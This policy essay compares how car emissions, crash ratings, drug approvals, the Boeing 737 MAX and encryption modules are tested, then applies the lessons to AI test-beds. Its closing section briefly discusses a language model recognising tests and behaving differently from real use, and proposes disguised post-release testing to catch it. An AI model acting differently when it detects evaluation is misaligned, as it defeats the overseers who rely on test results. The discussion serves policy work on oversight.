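| Product | Who runs the tests | Does sale depend on passing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car emissions | The manufacturer; a government laboratory repeats some of the tests | Yes |
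| Crash ratings | An institute that car insurers fund | No |
| New drugs | The drug company; government reviewers study its data | Yes |
| Airliners | The manufacturer, some of whose employees check the work on the government's behalf | Yes |
| Encryption products | Private laboratories that the seller hires; NIST reviews their reports | Only for sales to the US government |

In none of these cases does the government run most of the tests itself. The emissions laboratory comes closest to a test-bed.

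### Car emissions

A manufacturer can't sell a new car model in the United States until the EPA certifies that its exhaust meets the legal limits. The manufacturer sorts its cars into groups with similar engines, tests the version in each group that it expects to pollute most, and sends the EPA the results. In the late 2000s the EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, repeated the test for about 15% of the groups, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*. The EPA picked two-thirds of these at random and the rest for signs of risk, such as new technology or a result close to the limit. It did not certify a car that failed twice.

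An older programme gives some evidence that surprise checks change companies' behaviour. In the mid-1970s the EPA found that some cars coming off the assembly line polluted more than the prototypes it had certified. It began ordering manufacturers, without notice, to test cars straight off the line, and it could suspend sales of a model that failed. Manufacturers were soon testing 100 times as many cars as the EPA audited, and by the mid-1980s failures were rare. There is no comparison group, so better technology may explain part of the decline in failures. But a sudden suspension cost a manufacturer far more than extra testing did, so it is plausible that the audits changed manufacturers' behaviour.

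The weakness of the laboratory test was that everyone knew what it involved. EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* describes how cars run on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, through standard cycles of city, highway and aggressive driving. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was on the treadmill. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, the signals it used included steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

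The EPA also tested used cars, but in the same laboratory and with the same procedures, so the software could defeat those tests too.

Outsiders found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars carrying portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed on a dynamometer in California. Poor engine maintenance couldn't explain the gap, because the same cars were tested in both settings.

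After independent engineers found that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more on the road than in official tests, the company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but the recall barely reduced emissions. The EPA and California then refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests. Ending the fraud took both the engineers, who had no power over Volkswagen, and the regulators, who had missed it for years but could withhold certification.

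The EPA could have tested cars on the road sooner. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the government over software that worked similarly to Volkswagen's, and in 2005 the agency launched a programme of road tests for heavy trucks. It didn't do the same for cars until Volkswagen was caught, when it told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions it wouldn't announce. A team led by Steven Barrett at MIT estimated that the extra pollution from the Volkswagen cars in the United States through 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths.

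### Crash ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings from "good" to "poor", but it can't keep a car off the market. Federal law sets minimum crash standards, though manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet them.

In the institute's side-impact test, introduced in 2003, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. In the first year, 17% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, compared with all of those tested in 2010.

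*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by the institute's researchers Teoh and Lund, tested whether the ratings predicted deaths, using American crash records from 2000 to 2009. Among drivers in police-recorded left-side crashes, 347 per 100,000 died in vehicles rated poor, compared with 92 per 100,000 in vehicles rated good. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that the risk of death was 70% lower in vehicles rated good. Every vehicle in the study had side airbags as standard, so the airbags alone can't account for the difference.

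The study is good evidence that the test measures something that matters, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the improvement, because new federal rules and an industry agreement were also pushing manufacturers to make the sides of vehicles safer. Better-rated vehicles also mostly did better in other kinds of crash. Teoh and Lund think stronger structures helped there too, but the pattern could also mean that more careful people buy better-rated cars.

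A later test had a smaller effect. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began driving cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that catches only the front corner on the driver's side. The IIHS study *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that the share of vehicles rated good rose from about 10% to nearly all, and that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Federal records don't identify corner crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes, and the benefit in corner crashes alone is probably larger.

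Manufacturers responded quickly to this test, but some improved only what it measured. Automotive Fleet reported that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating, and Purdue Engineering's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists the Toyota RAV4 as poor. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, told Green Car Reports that quick fixes on one side were better in the short term than delaying improvements altogether. That is a fair defence, since many cars carry only a driver. The institute now tests both sides and, according to IIHS's *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid*, gives the car the lower of the two ratings.

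Ratings can work even if a poor one doesn't stop a car from being sold, because buyers want safe cars. David Zuby of the institute told Autoblog (2011) that manufacturers improve their cars to meet this demand and can advertise a good rating. A company that ignores the test therefore risks losing customers to its competitors.

### Drug review deadlines

American drug approval grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* reports that the drug killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA, which had 60 days to object.

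That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. When the application arrived in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly judged it incomplete, which restarted the deadline each time, until doctors in Europe connected the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Kelsey's requests for more data prevented a catastrophe, though developers might reasonably fear similar requests from the energy secretary under S. 2938.

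By the 1980s patients and companies were complaining that FDA drug reviews took too long. After a 1992 law introduced user fees and new deadlines, average review times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 months in ten years. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, cite an estimate that the law caused about two-thirds of the fall.

There is still dispute over whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found errors in the first version of his study. In the corrected version, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That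 is about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result noticeably.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), had similar results. Decisions piled up before deadlines. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The analysis adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Carpenter's team suspected that hurried reviewers gave too little attention to labels and plans for managing risks, which they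 settle last.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious explanations. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the agency's staff were well placed to spot mistakes in its records.

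Researchers also disagree about whether faster reviews in general led to more harm. In *The risk we bear*, Olson found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, those reviewed faster had more reports of serious reactions. Grabowski and Wang found no such link among drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002 once they allowed for novelty and how long other countries had already used the drug. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), a simple before-and-after comparison, counted 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law and 21.2 per 100 before it, but couldn't show that the law caused the difference.

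Haste may make approvals less safe even without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in several countries approve more than twice as many drugs in December as in an average month, although none of them has a year-end quota. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union. Companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December decision, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. The reports are voluntary, so they also reflect how many people take a drug and how closely doctors watch it, though the American results held up after adjusting for market size.

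Rushing the last stage of a review seems more likely than not to do modest harm, but the evidence doesn't support a confident figure.

Slow reviews also lead to deaths, because patients wait longer for drugs that would help them. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner each drug reached patients because of the 1992 law, then used sales to value the extra months. They concluded that faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

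The gain in years of life is less certain than it looks because it was converted from a sum of money, not measured by counting patients. Dividing the $18–31 billion in benefits by $100,000 per year of life gives 180,000 to 310,000 years. At $300,000 per year, a value the paper also considers, the gain falls to between 60,000 and 103,000 years, not far above the supposed maximum loss.

That maximum is also doubtful. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that one of the withdrawn drugs, the painkiller Vioxx, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of the patients in the lower estimate died and each lost ten years, Vioxx alone took away 220,000 years of life. The FDA might have approved it even after a slower review, so the 1992 law may not have caused this loss. But a single mistake with a popular product can outweigh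 the benefits of many quick approvals.

Even a careful review misses rare harms. Companies usually test a drug on several thousand people in its final trials, and Grabowski and Wang note that this normally won't reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Three cases among 3,000 patients could easily be coincidence. The People's Pharmacy reported on a study of 222 medicines approved between 2001 and 2010. A third of them later raised serious safety concerns, and most of those stayed on sale with new warnings.

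### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Certified Safe*, which takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model, points out that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people. The 2010–2024 count also excludes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened abroad. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

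American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, well enough to judge it. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing didn't fully update the safety documents it gave the FAA, so the agency assessed a less powerful version than the one Boeing sold.

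The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 was harsher. It found that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. According to the report, some of the employees with delegated duties knew of the test, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

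An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had reached a different conclusion in January 2020, that delegation was a sound system the FAA should keep improving. These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, since nobody seriously proposed that the FAA do all of Boeing's checks itself. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could do the work, and created penalties for managers who interfered with those employees.

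Delegation doesn't explain the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came before the software was ready.

### Encryption products

Since 1995, NIST and a Canadian partner agency have validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. Other buyers may choose unvalidated ones, so this is a working example of a test required only for government customers. A seller hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module against a public standard and sends a report to NIST for review.

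NIST reported that the laboratories found security flaws in nearly half of 164 modules tested in the programme's early years. Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies with validated modules suffer fewer break-ins.

The best-known problem is the wait for NIST's review, which by 2024 could keep a module in the queue for more than a year after the laboratory had finished. NIST responded with interim certificates, which require less review than full certificates and last two years instead of five, and with a project to automate much of the work.

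Long waits do more damage because a certificate covers one exact version. When someone finds a flaw, an agency may have to choose between a certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. The rules allow quicker handling of small changes, but there is still an incentive to leave certified code alone.

A certificate also covers only part of a product. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read a server's memory. The flaw was outside OpenSSL's validated module, so servers that used the module could still be vulnerable. Certification requirements can themselves introduce flaws. In 2019 Yubico replaced some of its government-certified security keys because they generated partly predictable numbers just after being switched on. The predictable data came from self-tests that the standard required, and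 the ordinary version of the key didn't have the problem.

### What carries over to AI

Surprise checks backed by a real penalty should work at least as well for AI as they did for cars. A test-bed can't fully review every weekly update, but it could examine a random 15% of them more closely. A developer that stopped testing its own updates would then have about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of going ten weeks without being checked. As with cars, most of the benefit would come from developers' own extra testing, though the checks would deter only carelessness that a test can detect.

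Volkswagen's example supports testing the same system in two settings and comparing the results. After release, testers could open ordinary customer accounts, give the model tasks that look like normal work, and check whether it behaves as it did in the laboratory. This would catch a developer that sold a less cautious version than the one it submitted for testing.

Disguised testing would be less reliable if the model itself were distinguishing tests from real use. Volkswagen's software checked a few signals, and instruments in the back of the car didn't affect any of them. A language model processes everything the testers send it, so a disguised test can still contain clues. Penalties also matter less here, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, and the threat of prosecution can discourage others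 from doing the same.

Published ratings are a poor substitute for the power to block a release when the danger is misuse. Car buyers have a reason to heed safety ratings because they ride in the cars, but a model used for hacking mostly harms people who never bought it, and some customers would prefer the model with the worst rating. Ratings could still help with harms to the customer, such as an agent deleting a company's files or leaking its data. They might also work faster than they did for cars, because an AI developer can release an improved model within months.

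A gap like the passenger-side one could appear under either kind of scheme, because developers will improve whatever a test-bed measures and may neglect closely related dangers without breaking any rule. Car safety researchers could find the gap because they had a clear idea of what counted as harm and good records of it. The United States records every fatal road crash along with the model of each car, but no comparable register links cyberattacks or poisonings to AI models. Until one exists, test-bed scores could rise for years without anyone knowing whether the testing had made people safer.

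The drug studies don't show how many days an AI review should take. Their estimates of the losses from delay depend on what particular medicines did for patients, and nobody has a similar estimate for frontier models. AI reviewers would probably also tend to finish work just before a deadline, since this happens in several countries and with informal deadlines as well as legal ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest re-examining drugs approved in a rush. A test-bed could likewise re-examine models whose reviews finish in the last two days before a deadline, and record the dates so that researchers can check later whether those models caused more problems.

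Developers will still run most of the tests on their own models, as Boeing did on its aircraft. The 737 MAX inquiries suggest three conditions for relying on that work: the people doing the checks can report to the government without going through their managers, the government has enough experts to understand the reports, and the developer must disclose changes made to the product after a review. The FRONTIER Act's rule on auditors' reports would meet the first condition. The third is harder to meet with AI because developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

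NIST's encryption programme shows that government purchasing can get companies to accept tests without a general ban on selling untested products. But the programme certifies one fixed version of a product, which would suit AI badly. A model held back a year for approval would be obsolete, and a developer that needed a new certificate for every repair might leave a known jailbreak open. A test-bed should let developers strengthen safeguards at once and check the change afterwards.

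All five industries can also correct mistakes after sale, at least partly. Volkswagen bought back or repaired hundreds of thousands of cars, drug companies withdraw medicines, and airlines grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The EPA could move staff from checking new cars to checking used ones partly because it can order a recall. A developer that keeps its weights private is in a similar position, so there are good precedents for testing its model fairly quickly before release and monitoring it closely afterward. These precedents don't apply to published weights, because nobody can recall them.
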